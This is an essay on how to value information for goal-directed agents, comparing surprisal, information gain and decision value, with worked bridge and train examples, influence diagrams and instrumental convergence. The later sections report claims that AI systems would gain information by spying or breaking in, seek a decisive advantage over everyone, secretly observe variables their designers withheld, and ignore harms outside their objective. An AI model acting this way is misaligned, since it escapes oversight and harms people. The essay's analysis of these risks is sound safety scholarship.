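# Why goal-directed agents may prefer useful data to surprising data

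## Three ways to rank data: by surprise, by what it teaches and by its use

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a commuter, a chess program or a warehouse robot. Most agents have incomplete knowledge, and most can gather more data before they act, by looking, asking, measuring or reading. This takes time and effort, so an agent needs some way to tell which data are worth having. Mathematicians and engineers have proposed several scores for this, which can rank the same data in completely different orders.

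Suppose an agent has to catch a train and can have either a recording of radio static or a printed timetable. It should take the timetable, even though it could guess most of the contents in advance. The static is about as unpredictable as data can be, so it scores much higher than the timetable on one standard measure of information. An agent that maximised that measure would choose the static and miss its train.

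### Surprise

The measure comes from telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wanted to know how much capacity a communication line needs. The answer depends on how many messages a sender might choose from and how likely each one is, so Shannon set their meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

The surprisal of a single observation x is a measure of how unexpected it is to the agent:

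surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability the agent gave to x beforehand, and surprisal is measured in bits. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit. If a railway cancels one train in 32, news of a cancellation has a surprisal of 5 bits, and news that the train is running has about 0.05.

Entropy is the average surprisal of a source:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the daily notice about that train, the entropy is 1/32 × 5 plus 31/32 × 0.046, or about 0.2 bits. It is low because the notice is unsurprising on most days. Shannon showed that, for a given number of possible outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely, so pure noise ranks highest. The static, stored as a million binary digits that are each as likely to be 0 as 1, has a surprisal of a million bits.

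Shannon's own samples of text show the same thing. One, which begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ", is a string of letters and spaces drawn at random from 27 equally likely symbols, so each symbol carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, counting only patterns that span about eight letters or fewer, which leaves around 2.4 bits per letter. Gibberish therefore carries about twice as much information per letter as prose, and a line would need about twice the capacity to transmit it faithfully. Information per letter measures the capacity needed to transmit a text, but not whether the text is worth reading.

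### What the data teaches

To say what data teaches, one has to name a second quantity, the thing that the agent is trying to find out. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, carried Shannon's mathematics over to scientific experiments in this way. The experimenter starts with a probability distribution over some unknown Z, and the experiment will produce data Y. The information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of Z:

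information gain = H(Z) − E[H(Z | Y)]

The second term is the uncertainty about Z that remains after the agent sees the data, averaged over the possible results. An agent that thinks its train is equally likely to leave from platform 1 or platform 2 has 1 bit of uncertainty about the platform. A timetable that lists platforms removes all of that uncertainty, so the information gain is 1 bit.

Mutual information is the same number written as a property of two variables:

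I(Z; Y) = H(Z) − H(Z | Y)

Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that mutual information is symmetric and is zero when the two variables are independent. Wet umbrellas in a hallway and rain in the street have high mutual information, and an observer learns as many bits about the rain from the umbrellas as about the umbrellas from the rain. Static and train platforms have no mutual information, so after a million bits of static the agent is as unsure of its platform as before.

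A short identity explains how data can be so surprising and teach so little. It appears, in slightly different notation, in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda for agents that learn by trial and error:

H(Y) = E[H(Y | Z)] + I(Y; Z)

The entropy of an observation has two parts. The irreducible (aleatoric) part is the randomness that would remain even for an observer who knew Z. The reducible (epistemic) part comes from not knowing Z and equals the information gain. With static, all million bits are irreducible. An agent that walks into an unmapped part of a building also cannot predict what it will observe, but much of that entropy is reducible, because the agent learns the layout by looking around.

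How much information an agent gains from data depends on the choice of Z. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a fair die. If the "state of the world" includes the face the die shows, then every throw yields log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, of information gain, and an agent that collected information gain could throw dice forever. Similarly, static provides a million bits of information about what is on the recording but none about the platform. Calling data "informative" is therefore incomplete without specifying what it is informative about.

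Information gain is also an average over possible observations, and a single observation can leave an agent less certain than before. For example, an agent that is 95% sure its train leaves from platform 1 may hear a garbled announcement about platform changes and become only 50% sure. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which concerns agents that retrieve documents as they reason, distinguishes the expected gain, which is never negative for a rational agent, from the gain the agent actually realises.

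None of this makes predictable data better than surprising data. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) compares a screen of white noise with a room that is always dark. The noise is impossible to predict and the darkness soon becomes trivial to predict, but Schmidhuber counts both as boring because neither contains a regularity left for the observer to learn. Unlike Lindley's measure, his scores data by how much the learner improves at compressing what it has seen, but the two measures agree on these extreme cases.

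### What the data is for

An agent can learn a great deal about something that makes no difference to it. In *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984), the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard objected that Shannon's measure of information uses only probabilities and leaves out consequences. If losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Howard observed, then news of either carries the same amount of information.

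Howard's remedy was to price data by the decision it improves. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding with the data minus the expected utility of deciding without it, before any cost of getting it:

VoI(Y) = E[ max over a of E(U | a, Y) ] − max over a of E(U | a)

Here a ranges over the available actions, and U is utility, a number for how good the outcome is to the agent. In the left term, the agent sees the data before picking its best action, and the formula averages over the possible data. In the right term, the agent picks its best action without seeing the data.

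Suppose the agent has time to reach only one platform, and that catching the train is worth 1 and missing it 0. Its expected utility is 0.5 if it guesses and 1 if it has the timetable, so the timetable is worth 0.5. After seeing the static, the agent can still only guess, so the static is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the agent instead has time to walk to both platforms with no loss of utility, the timetable still yields 1 bit of information about the platform, but its value drops to zero because the agent would catch the train anyway. The data and the information gain are the same in both cases, so the difference in value comes from the change in the decision.

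Some analysts instead measure the value of data in money, as the most a decision maker would pay for it. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, Hazen and Sounderpandian proved in 1999 that, within a single decision problem, this buying price ranks data in the same order as the gain in expected utility if the decision maker's attitude to risk is constant.

In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The company wins if it bids below its rivals. Without more information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise that profit by 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it. By Shannon's measure, the rival bid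 is only one bit more uncertain than the cost at any given precision, because its range is twice as wide. Yet learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much, because only that knowledge lets the company control whether it wins the contract. Learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

Ranking data by information gain can fail to track value even when the information is about the best decision itself. Tuisov (2026) gives an example in *Search as Computation Allocation*, a study of how algorithms should allocate effort before they return an answer. In a version adapted here to trains, with round numbers, an agent must guess which side the train doors will open on, which is a fair coin-flip, and whether there is a strike, which has a probability of 10%. The penalty for a wrong guess is 1 for the doors and 100 for the strike. Finding out about the doors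 yields a full bit and reduces the expected penalty by 0.5, whereas finding out about the strike yields only 0.47 bits but reduces it by 10. An agent that ranked the two by information gain would ask about the doors. Tuisov proves that the resulting shortfall in value can be arbitrarily large.

Information gain does limit how valuable data can be. If the agent's loss depends only on Z and never exceeds some maximum L, then the value of one further observation is at most L × √(I/2), where I is the information gain about Z in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At 0.02 nats, the observation can reduce the expected loss by at most a tenth of L. Data that gives no information about Z, like the static, therefore has no value, but even a lot of information about Z doesn't guarantee value.

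Tuisov considers an agent whose only task is to state probabilities for Z, and whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For that agent, the value of an observation equals its information gain. This fits Lindley's purpose, since he had in mind experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Howard's formula for the value of information, however, requires a decision and a utility function. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) notes that value of information does not directly cover inquiry with no specified decision at the end.

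### Fixed objectives and three separate claims

An agent's objective is what it is trying to bring about. It is written as a utility function or, in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as a reward function that scores each step. An objective is fixed if learning does not change it. For example, the traveller may revise its beliefs about platforms, but its objective is still to catch the train.

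Which data an agent should pursue depends partly on whether its objective is fixed. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares agents that explore by information gain with agents that explore according to their uncertainty about how much reward an action will lead to. It measures them by regret, the reward an agent forgoes relative to one that knew the environment from the start. The paper proves that raw information gain is a poor guide under a fixed reward function. It shrinks with repeated visits faster than the error in the agent's estimates does, so the agent can stop exploring too soon and abandon the best action. A corrected version avoids this problem. It has no advantage over exploring by reward uncertainty when the reward function is fixed, but it does when an adversary chooses new goals based on the data the agent has collected. Such an agent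 has reason to learn about its environment in general, because it cannot tell which part the next goal will depend on.

The train-catcher wants the timetable only because it helps them catch the train, so getting it is an instrumental goal. Schmidhuber claims more broadly that any intelligent system with future goals has reason to find regularities in its past observations, "simply to improve its ability to plan ahead". Instrumental convergence is the still broader thesis that agents with very different objectives would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources and information.

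Discussions of this thesis often conflate three claims that need different support: that useful data serves an objective better than surprising data, that an optimal agent would therefore seek useful data, and that trained systems actually seek it.

If "useful" data means data with a positive value of information, then it is almost true by definition that useful data serves an objective better. It is also a theorem that the value of information is never negative for an ideal reasoner, because the agent can always ignore the data and do what it would have done anyway.

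An optimal agent seeks such data only if the data is within reach and worth the resources needed to get it. The agent must also look ahead, because an observation that is worthless by itself can lead to a valuable one, as a library catalogue does. Tuisov shows that an optimal agent stops as soon as no further step is worth the resources it uses, counting the value of any later steps it makes possible. The agent therefore turns down some data that would have taught it a good deal. These claims belong to decision theory and can be settled with proofs.

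Whether trained systems seek useful data has to be tested, because they are not optimal agents and theorems about optimal agents do not apply to them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of a signal by what a perfectly rational agent could gain from it, and treats that agent's performance as an upper bound on what anyone with the same signals can achieve. A real system can have the timetable but misread it or never consult it. Schmidhuber accepts that an ideal learning algorithm would discover the uses of curiosity unaided, but he recommends building curiosity in because real machines have limited computing power and rewards are often rare.

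Designers who follow that advice give the system an intrinsic reward, which is a reward for novelty, surprise or learning that supplements or replaces the reward for the task. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* describes agents whose training reward is based on information gain. If such an agent looks up informative documents, it may do so only because it was rewarded for it, so the behaviour is weak evidence that the agent seeks information as a means to its task. Better evidence would come from a system rewarded only for the task.

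## A route choice: four datasets valued for one decision

An agent has to drive to a town across a river. The short route goes over a bridge, which is open with probability 0.9. If the agent takes this route, it gets 10 points if the bridge is open and 0 if the bridge is closed. The long route uses another crossing that never closes, so the agent always gets 6 points. The agent must choose before it sets out and cannot turn back.

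Without any data, the short route has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent takes it. Before it leaves, it can look at one of four datasets:

- Dataset A is a report on the bridge that is always right.
- Dataset B is a record of 1,000 flips of a coin that the agent knows to be fair.
- Dataset C is a survey of roadside insects. It settles 20 yes-or-no questions on which the agent had even odds.
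- Dataset D is a report on the bridge that is right 80% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed.

### Three rankings of the same data

B has by far the highest average surprisal, because every possible sequence of 1,000 fair flips has a surprisal of 1,000 bits. The survey has 20 bits, one for each question. Report A has a surprisal of 0.15 bits when the message is "open" and 3.32 bits when it is "closed", which averages to 0.469 bits. Report D has a higher average than A, at 0.827 bits, because its errors make it harder to predict. Its message is "closed" with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, although the bridge is closed only a tenth of the time.

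We measure information gain about the state of the bridge, the 20 insect facts and the bias of the coin, which together are everything the agent might want to learn about its surroundings. The flips give no information about any of these, since the agent already knows the coin is fair. The survey gives 20 bits and report A gives 0.469. Of the 0.827 bits in report D, 0.722 come from the report's random errors, which leaves 0.105 bits about the bridge.

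With report A, the agent reads "open" nine times in ten, takes the short route and gets 10. Otherwise it reads "closed", takes the long route and gets 6. Its expected payoff is 9.6, compared with 9 without the report, so A is worth 0.6. After B or C, the agent still believes that the bridge is open with probability 0.9, so it takes the short route and still expects 9. Both reports are therefore worth nothing. Report D is also worth nothing, for a less obvious reason explained below.

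| Dataset | Entropy (bits) | Information gain about bridge, insects and coin bias (bits) | Value (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: perfect bridge report | 0.469 (4th) | 0.469 (2nd) | 0.6 (1st) |
| B: 1,000 coin flips | 1,000 (1st) | 0 (4th) | 0 |
| C: insect survey | 20 (2nd) | 20 (1st) | 0 |
| D: 80% bridge report | 0.827 (3rd) | 0.105 (3rd) | 0 |

Each score ranks a different dataset first, and A, the only dataset that helps the agent, ranks last by entropy. An optimal agent would give up as much as 0.6 points to get A. It might accept the other datasets, but it would not give up any points for them.

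This ranking by value depends on the agent's objective. Suppose the agent instead earned a point for every insect fact it reported correctly and none for reaching the town. It would expect to get 10 of the 20 facts right by guessing and would get all 20 right with the survey, so C would be worth 10 points and the other three datasets nothing. Even the coin flips would be valuable to an agent that earned points by reciting them. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) measures the largest factor by which data could raise the payoff under any objective, whereas this agent needs to know what each dataset is worth under its own.

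### Where surprise comes in

Surprise is still related to value. If the agent were certain that the bridge was open, report A would have zero entropy and zero value, because a message the agent can predict with certainty changes neither its beliefs nor its choice.

In this example, all of A's value comes from its surprising message, "closed". When the agent reads "open", it takes the route it would have taken anyway. When it reads "closed", which happens a tenth of the time, it switches routes and gets 6 instead of 0, so A is worth 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Data must therefore be at least a little surprising to have value, but B and C show that surprise is not enough.

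### A relevant report that changes nothing

The flips and the survey are worthless because they have nothing to do with the bridge. Report D reduces the agent's uncertainty about the bridge, so one might expect it to be worth something.

Over 100 typical days, the bridge is open on 90 and closed on 10. The report wrongly reads "closed" on 18 of the open days and correctly reads "closed" on 8 of the closed days. An agent that reads "closed" should therefore still believe that the bridge is open with probability 18/26, or 69%. The short route then has an expected payoff of 6.92, which is less than the 9 expected without the report but still more than 6. After an "open" report, the short route's expected payoff is 9.73. The agent takes the short route in both cases, so its average payoff is 0.26 × 6.92 + 0.74 × 9.73 = 9, the same as without the report.

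*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) proves a general version of this. It defines a "confidence set", the range of beliefs for which whatever was best before the data arrived remains best. If the data cannot move the agent's belief outside that range, the agent can ignore the data without loss, so the data have no value. The paper also proves the converse, that any chance of moving the belief outside the range gives the data positive value.

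The short route is at least as good as the long one when the probability that the bridge is open is 0.6 or more, so the driver's range runs from 0.6 to 1. Report D moves the driver's belief from 0.9 to either 0.69 or 0.97. Both are inside the range, so the short route remains the better choice. Report A moves the belief to 0 or 1, and at 0 the long route is better. Whenever a report lowers the belief below 0.6, switching routes gains the driver ten times the shortfall. With Report A, the shortfall is 0.6 and occurs a tenth of the time, so the report is worth 10 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.6 points, as before.

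How accurate would D have to be? If it is right with probability q, then after a "closed" report the probability that the bridge is open is

0.9(1 − q) / [0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q]

This falls to 0.6 when q = 6/7, or about 86%. Above that accuracy, the report's value is 4.2q − 3.6, which comes to 0.18 at 90% accuracy and 0.6 at 100%. (A report that was wrong more than 6/7 of the time would also be useful, because the agent could assume the opposite of what it said.) At exactly 6/7, the report has no value to the agent, even though it conveys 0.158 bits about the bridge, a third of the total available.

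Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in a 1984 paper that the first small amount of information can be worthless. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) shows that this depends on which information the agent gets. Even a very small report has value if it is the best possible one of its size, but a small report almost always has none if it is the worst possible one.

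Report D could be replaced with an alarm that never sounds when the bridge is open and sounds on 30% of the occasions when it is closed. The alarm conveys 0.106 bits about the bridge, practically the same as D. But when it sounds, the agent knows that the bridge is closed and saves 6 points by taking the long route. This happens on 3% of days, so the alarm is worth 0.18 points. Report D's warnings are frequent but too weak to act on.

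But weak warnings can add up. Suppose the agent can get two reports like D, with independent errors. Both read "closed" on 10% of days, and on those days the probability that the bridge is open is 0.36. The short route is then worth 3.6, so the agent switches and gains 2.4. This makes the pair worth 0.24 points. Either report alone is worth nothing, so an agent that valued them separately would turn both down.

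The agent's initial belief matters just as much. If it had given the bridge a 0.6 probability of being open, the two routes would have been equally good, and the same 80% report would have been worth 1.44 points. Even a report that was right 51% of the time would have been worth about 0.05. De Lara and Gossner show that this is typical: an undecided agent gets the most from a small amount of information, because even weak evidence can make one option better than the other. A perfect report has the highest entropy when the probability that the bridge is open is 0.5, but it is most valuable at 0.6, where the agent is undecided.

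The distinction is useful in diagnosis. *From Answers to Policies* (2026) describes an AI system that chooses tests to find the cause of a problem. It notes that a test can rule out some possible causes without changing which repair is justified, and recommends recording in advance which result would change the next action. The driver would have no such result to record for report D, because nothing it could say would change the choice of route.

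### Rare events with high stakes

A change in the payoffs can make the same unreliable report valuable. Until now, an agent that found the bridge closed got 0 points. If it loses 20 points instead, the short route is still the better choice without data, with an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But after a "closed" report from D, the short route's expected payoff drops to 0.77, so the agent takes the long route. Report D is now worth 1.36 points, although its accuracy, its entropy and the 0.105 bits it provides about the bridge haven't changed. It has value whenever the agent would lose more than 3 points at a closed bridge.

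Very rare events can matter more than fairly rare ones. Suppose the bridge is always open but has a one in a thousand chance of giving way under the agent, which would lose it 1,000 points. The short route still looks better than the long one, with an expected payoff of 8.99. A perfect inspection report would almost always read "safe", so its entropy would be only 0.011 bits, about a fortieth of report A's. Yet it would be worth 1.006 points, well above A's 0.6. The rare warning has a surprisal of nearly 10 bits, as would an equally improbable message about the roadside insects, but only the warning has value, because the agent saves 1,006 points by heeding it.

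Higher stakes make information more valuable only up to a point. *The Value of Information in War*, an article on decision analysis, gives the example of someone who might buy a $25 umbrella before a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. The expected loss without the umbrella is $50, so buying it is the better choice. A perfect forecast would let the person buy the umbrella only if it was going to rain, at an average cost of $2.50, so the forecast is worth $22.50. It would be worth the same if the suit cost $50,000. Once the stakes are high enough that a person would take precautions anyway, a forecast can save at most the cost of needless precautions.

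In the umbrella example, too, the *unsurprising* message changes the decision. A forecast of rain has a surprisal of 3.32 bits, like the news that the bridge is closed, but the buyer would have bought the umbrella anyway. A dry forecast has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits, but it saves the buyer money. With a $100 suit, the buyer would go without the umbrella by default, and the forecast of rain would be the useful one. Which message matters therefore depends on the agent's default action as well as the probabilities.

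### Finding worthless data from a diagram

All of these values depended on exact numbers, which an agent or its designer often lacks. Without those numbers, either one can still rule out some data by knowing what influences what.

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows stand for causes. Its nodes are chance variables that describe the environment, decisions the agent makes, and utilities it tries to maximise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can see that variable before it chooses. The diagrams are common in AI safety research. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

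Here is the route choice before the agent has seen any data, with chance variables in round brackets, the decision in square brackets and the utility in angle brackets:

```
   (report D)
       ^
       |
 (bridge state) -------> <payoff> <------- [route]

 (insect facts) -------> (survey C)

 (coin flips B)
```

Report A has no node of its own because reading a perfect report amounts to seeing the state of the bridge. To test whether a dataset could be worth having, we add an arrow from it to the route and check whether it is connected to the payoff in some other way.

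Data is useful for a decision only if it is connected to the outcome in some way other than through the agent's own choice. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, give the example of an agent that earns a point for calling a coin correctly. It gets 1 point if it can see the coin and 0.5 on average if it cannot, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5 points. If the coin could influence the outcome only through the agent's choice, the agent could ignore the coin and make the best choice.

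The exact criterion comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. Their Theorem 9 covers problems with one decision and variables that the decision does not affect. A variable X can have a positive value of information only if it is still connected to a utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else that the agent observes. In symbols, X is worthless if

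X ⊥ U | D, other observations

where U stands for the utilities that the decision D can influence, and ⊥ means "d-separated from".

D-separation is a test of whether one variable could still carry information about another, given what the agent already knows. It considers every path of arrows between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If every path is blocked, the variables are d-separated and neither can provide any more information about the other. To tell whether a path is blocked, one checks it for three patterns.

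In a chain, one thing causes a second, which causes a third. Observing the second blocks the path, so the third adds no information about the first. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that uses a step counter to recommend how many calories a person should eat. An estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count would not help the system, because the estimate reflects how active the person is only through the step count, which the system already has.

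In a fork, one thing causes two others, and seeing the common cause blocks the path between them. The state of the bridge affects both report D and the payoff, so D is connected to the payoff. If the agent can see the bridge for itself, that connection disappears and D has no value, however accurate it is.

In the odd pattern, the collider, two things both cause a third. The path between the two causes is blocked until the agent observes their common effect. Suppose a warning light comes on when the bridge is closed, but also when beetles cover its sensor, which they do half the time. If the agent knows only that the light is on, the bridge is open with probability 0.82, so the agent still takes the short route. The agent learns nothing about the bridge from the beetles alone. But if the light is on and there are no beetles, the bridge must be closed. Knowing about both the light and the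 beetles is worth 0.3 points, so the beetle data becomes relevant to the goal when the agent can also see the light.

The criterion rules out the coin flips and the survey. Neither has a path to the payoff except through the agent's choice, so both are worthless for every set of probabilities and payoffs that fits the diagram. The criterion does not rule out datasets A or D.

Conversely, if a variable is connected in the required way, *some* set of probabilities and payoffs would make it valuable. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing such a case, much like the coin example in which a correct call pays. The criterion therefore identifies all the worthless data that can be identified from the structure of a single-decision problem alone. It cannot show that report D is worthless, because a more accurate report would have the same diagram.

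In 2019, Everitt and colleagues listed such overestimates among the limitations of their method. They cited an earlier theorem that connected variables are dependent for almost all probability distributions, and thought a similar result would probably hold for incentives. The bridge example suggests that no such result holds for the value of information. Report D is worthless at every accuracy from 1/7 to 6/7, and at 80% accuracy it stays worthless under small changes to the payoffs or the bridge's probability. When an agent has only a few actions to choose from, connected but worthless data need not be rare.

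The criterion is most useful for seeing how the value of one variable depends on what else the agent observes. In an example from *Agent Incentives*, a university uses a model to predict its applicants' grades. In this imagined cohort, race affects grades only by influencing which high school an applicant attended. Race therefore has no value to a model that sees the school, but it becomes valuable if the designers remove the school from the data, because it carries information about the school. Gender is unconnected to grades, so it has no value in either case.

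An agent may also want to know a variable that its designers never meant it to see. The 2019 paper explains that the agent might infer such a variable from what it can see, as the calorie system infers activity from steps. If the diagram leaves out some of what the agent can do, the agent might find a way to observe the variable directly, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

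### What the criterion leaves out

The 2021 theorem shows whether a variable could have value, but not how much, so it can't be used to rank A above a 90% report. Applying it requires knowing which variables influence which. It also assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of whatever it sees, which a trained system may not do.

The restriction to one decision is a limitation for information-seeking, because an agent that reads one bridge report and then decides whether to order another already faces more than one decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the result to several decisions, as long as the agent retains the information from earlier steps that matters later. The method removes worthless observations one at a time until none are left, because removing one can make another worthless.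 Any remaining observation of the environment could have value.

Agents that forget are harder to analyse. In an example from Carey and colleagues, an agent sees a coin and makes a first move, then has to call the coin without remembering it. The first move has no effect on the payoff, but the agent can use it to record the result by choosing one move for heads and another for tails. Observing that move before calling the coin is then worth 0.5. The paper leaves open whether the best known criterion for such agents identifies every observation that the structure shows to be worthless.

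### Side effects outside the objective

An uncomfortable consequence of the criterion is that information about harm can have no value to the agent. Suppose a rare beetle may be nesting on the short road, and driving there would destroy the nests. A person planning the trip might well want to know whether the nests are there, since that affects how much harm the trip would do. In the diagram, the nests and the route both have arrows to the harm, but the harm has no arrow to the payoff. The presence of nests is therefore d-separated from the payoff, so checking for them has no value to the agent. An optimal agent will not check if doing so lowers its payoff at all.

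The driver would destroy the beetles' nests every time it took the short route, without any hostility to beetles, without meaning to, and without a reason to check. Everitt and colleagues similarly point out that, for control, every optimal policy may affect a variable in a particular way even though the agent has no incentive to influence it.

The consequence holds only for side effects that have no path to the objective. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) notes that a variable which contributes no value itself may still matter through its effects. If the agent is fined 5 points for driving over the nests, the harm gains an arrow to the payoff. With even odds that the nests are there, the short route is now worth 6.5, and the agent would still take it without looking. If it knew the nests were there, it would take the long route and get 6 instead of 4. Finding out is therefore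 worth 1 point, more than the perfect report on the bridge was worth in the original problem.

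## An agent whose goal is unknown: which data would it seek anyway?

Judging the value of the driver's four datasets required knowing that the driver wanted to reach the town. An observer may have no idea what an unfamiliar agent wants. If the thesis of instrumental convergence is right, the observer can still predict some of the things the agent will pursue. These usually include information, though it is harder to predict which information.

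### Information as an instrumental goal

The thesis comes mainly from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. Such systems would model their own workings, improve and protect themselves, and acquire resources. Gathering information is close to self-improvement, though Omohundro does not list it as a separate drive here. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a lecture transcript, Omohundro (2009) pointed out that a system which learns faster within its domain will perform better "forever".

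In a later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined a robot that only wants to win chess games. It needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro expected such systems to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". He meant this tendency to be universal, but the robot buys chess books in particular because its goal is to win at chess.

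Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form. Some things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed information together with cognitive enhancement, since both lead to better decisions, and wrote that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information", though not necessarily all. An agent with reliable expert advisers, for example, may need little knowledge of its own. Bostrom's example of an animal that stops needing to think is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

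Bostrom expected an agent with open-ended goals to value improving its own thinking especially highly if it could become the first superintelligence and so gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

### Why free data cannot hurt an ideal agent

These arguments are informal, but one part of them rests on the theorem that the value of information is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved it in answer to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. Someone considering a bet on a horse could estimate its chances from the choice of jockey alone, or from everything they know about the race. On the view of probability that Ayer was criticising, both estimates are correct relative to the evidence behind them, so he asked why the bettor should prefer the second.

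Good replied in a 1967 note that an agent can expect to do at least as well with more evidence as with less, if the evidence is free. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

The proof is short. Suppose an agent must choose an act a, and can first look at some data that will turn out to be E₁, E₂ or some other result Eₖ. The expected utility of an act is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result. An agent that chooses without looking therefore expects

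max over a of Σₖ P(Eₖ) EU(a | Eₖ)

If it looks first, it can pick a different act for each result, and it expects

Σₖ P(Eₖ) max over a of EU(a | Eₖ)

Whatever result the agent sees, it can still choose the act that was best without looking, so the best act given that result is at least as good. On average, then, choosing after looking is at least as good as choosing without looking. The two are equally good only if a single act is best after every result that could occur.

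The proof of Good's theorem doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so the theorem applies equally to an agent playing chess and one trying to catch a train. It gives both a reason not to refuse free data, because they lose nothing by looking at it. This is weaker than a reason to seek data, since it applies even to data that is worthless to them, such as a recording of static or a survey of roadside insects.

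### Where the theorem fails

The most common reason for an agent not to seek more data is that data takes time to collect, space to store and effort to process. Bostrom therefore allowed that an agent might prefer to know less.

Another exception arises when others react to what the agent knows. Suppose an agent owns a used car that is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound car is worth 8 to the agent and 10 to a buyer, and a faulty one is worth nothing to either. If neither knows which it is, the buyer will pay 4.5, and the agent will accept because it values the car at only 4 on average.

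A mechanic now offers the agent a free inspection. If the buyer doesn't find out, the agent can keep a sound car and sell a faulty one, for an average of 6.25, so the inspection is worth 1.75. But if the buyer knows about the inspection, there is no sale. The agent would sell a sound car only for 8 or more, so the buyer can infer that any car offered for less is faulty. At 8, the buyer would overpay, because the average car is worth only 5 to the buyer. The agent keeps a car worth 4 on average, half a point less than it would have had without the inspection. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the usual formula for the value of information assumes that other agents cannot see what an agent knows.

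*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives a stranger example. A reliable predictor fills two boxes before the agent chooses one. If the predictor expected the agent to look out of the window and check for rain, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected it not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks both predictions are equally likely. Without looking, it would take the white box, for an expected $1. If it looks, it will conclude that the predictor foresaw this and take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 at the original odds. Schwarz assumes that the agent judges acts by what they cause, so it should not look, even though the weather has nothing to do with the boxes.

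Good's theorem can also fail when an agent's utility depends on its own beliefs. Schwarz describes a reader who would rather read a crime novel than a biography because of the suspense. Suppose the unspoiled novel is worth 3, the biography 2 and the novel with a known ending 1. A free plot summary then lowers the value of the reader's best option from 3 to 2. According to Schwarz, the theorem fails here because the reader learns both who the villain is and that they now know it, and the second spoils the book.

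An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goal cannot rule out this last exception. The exception does not apply to an agent that cares only about the outside world, such as one that wants paperclips to exist whether or not it knows about them.

### Agents with random goals

Good's theorem takes the agent's utility function as given. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an observer's ignorance of that function by drawing it at random. The probability distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes leaves the probability unchanged. It must also give some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and zero probability to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney assumes nothing else about the goal, but does assume that there are at least three possible outcomes and that the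 agent maximises expected utility.

Tarsney then describes each situation as a set of lotteries, one for each strategy the agent could follow. A lottery lists the probability of each outcome under that strategy. Strategies can include choosing at random.

Suppose a drinks machine has three unmarked buttons, one each for tea, coffee and soup, and all six ways of wiring them are equally likely. The agent can press one button, and we do not know which drink it likes. Without data, every strategy gives it each drink with probability 1/3, so its set contains only that lottery. With a sheet that labels all three buttons, it can get any drink for certain or, by randomising, any lottery over the three drinks.

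Tarsney's first two propositions concern an agent that chooses between a smaller set of lotteries and a larger set that contains it:

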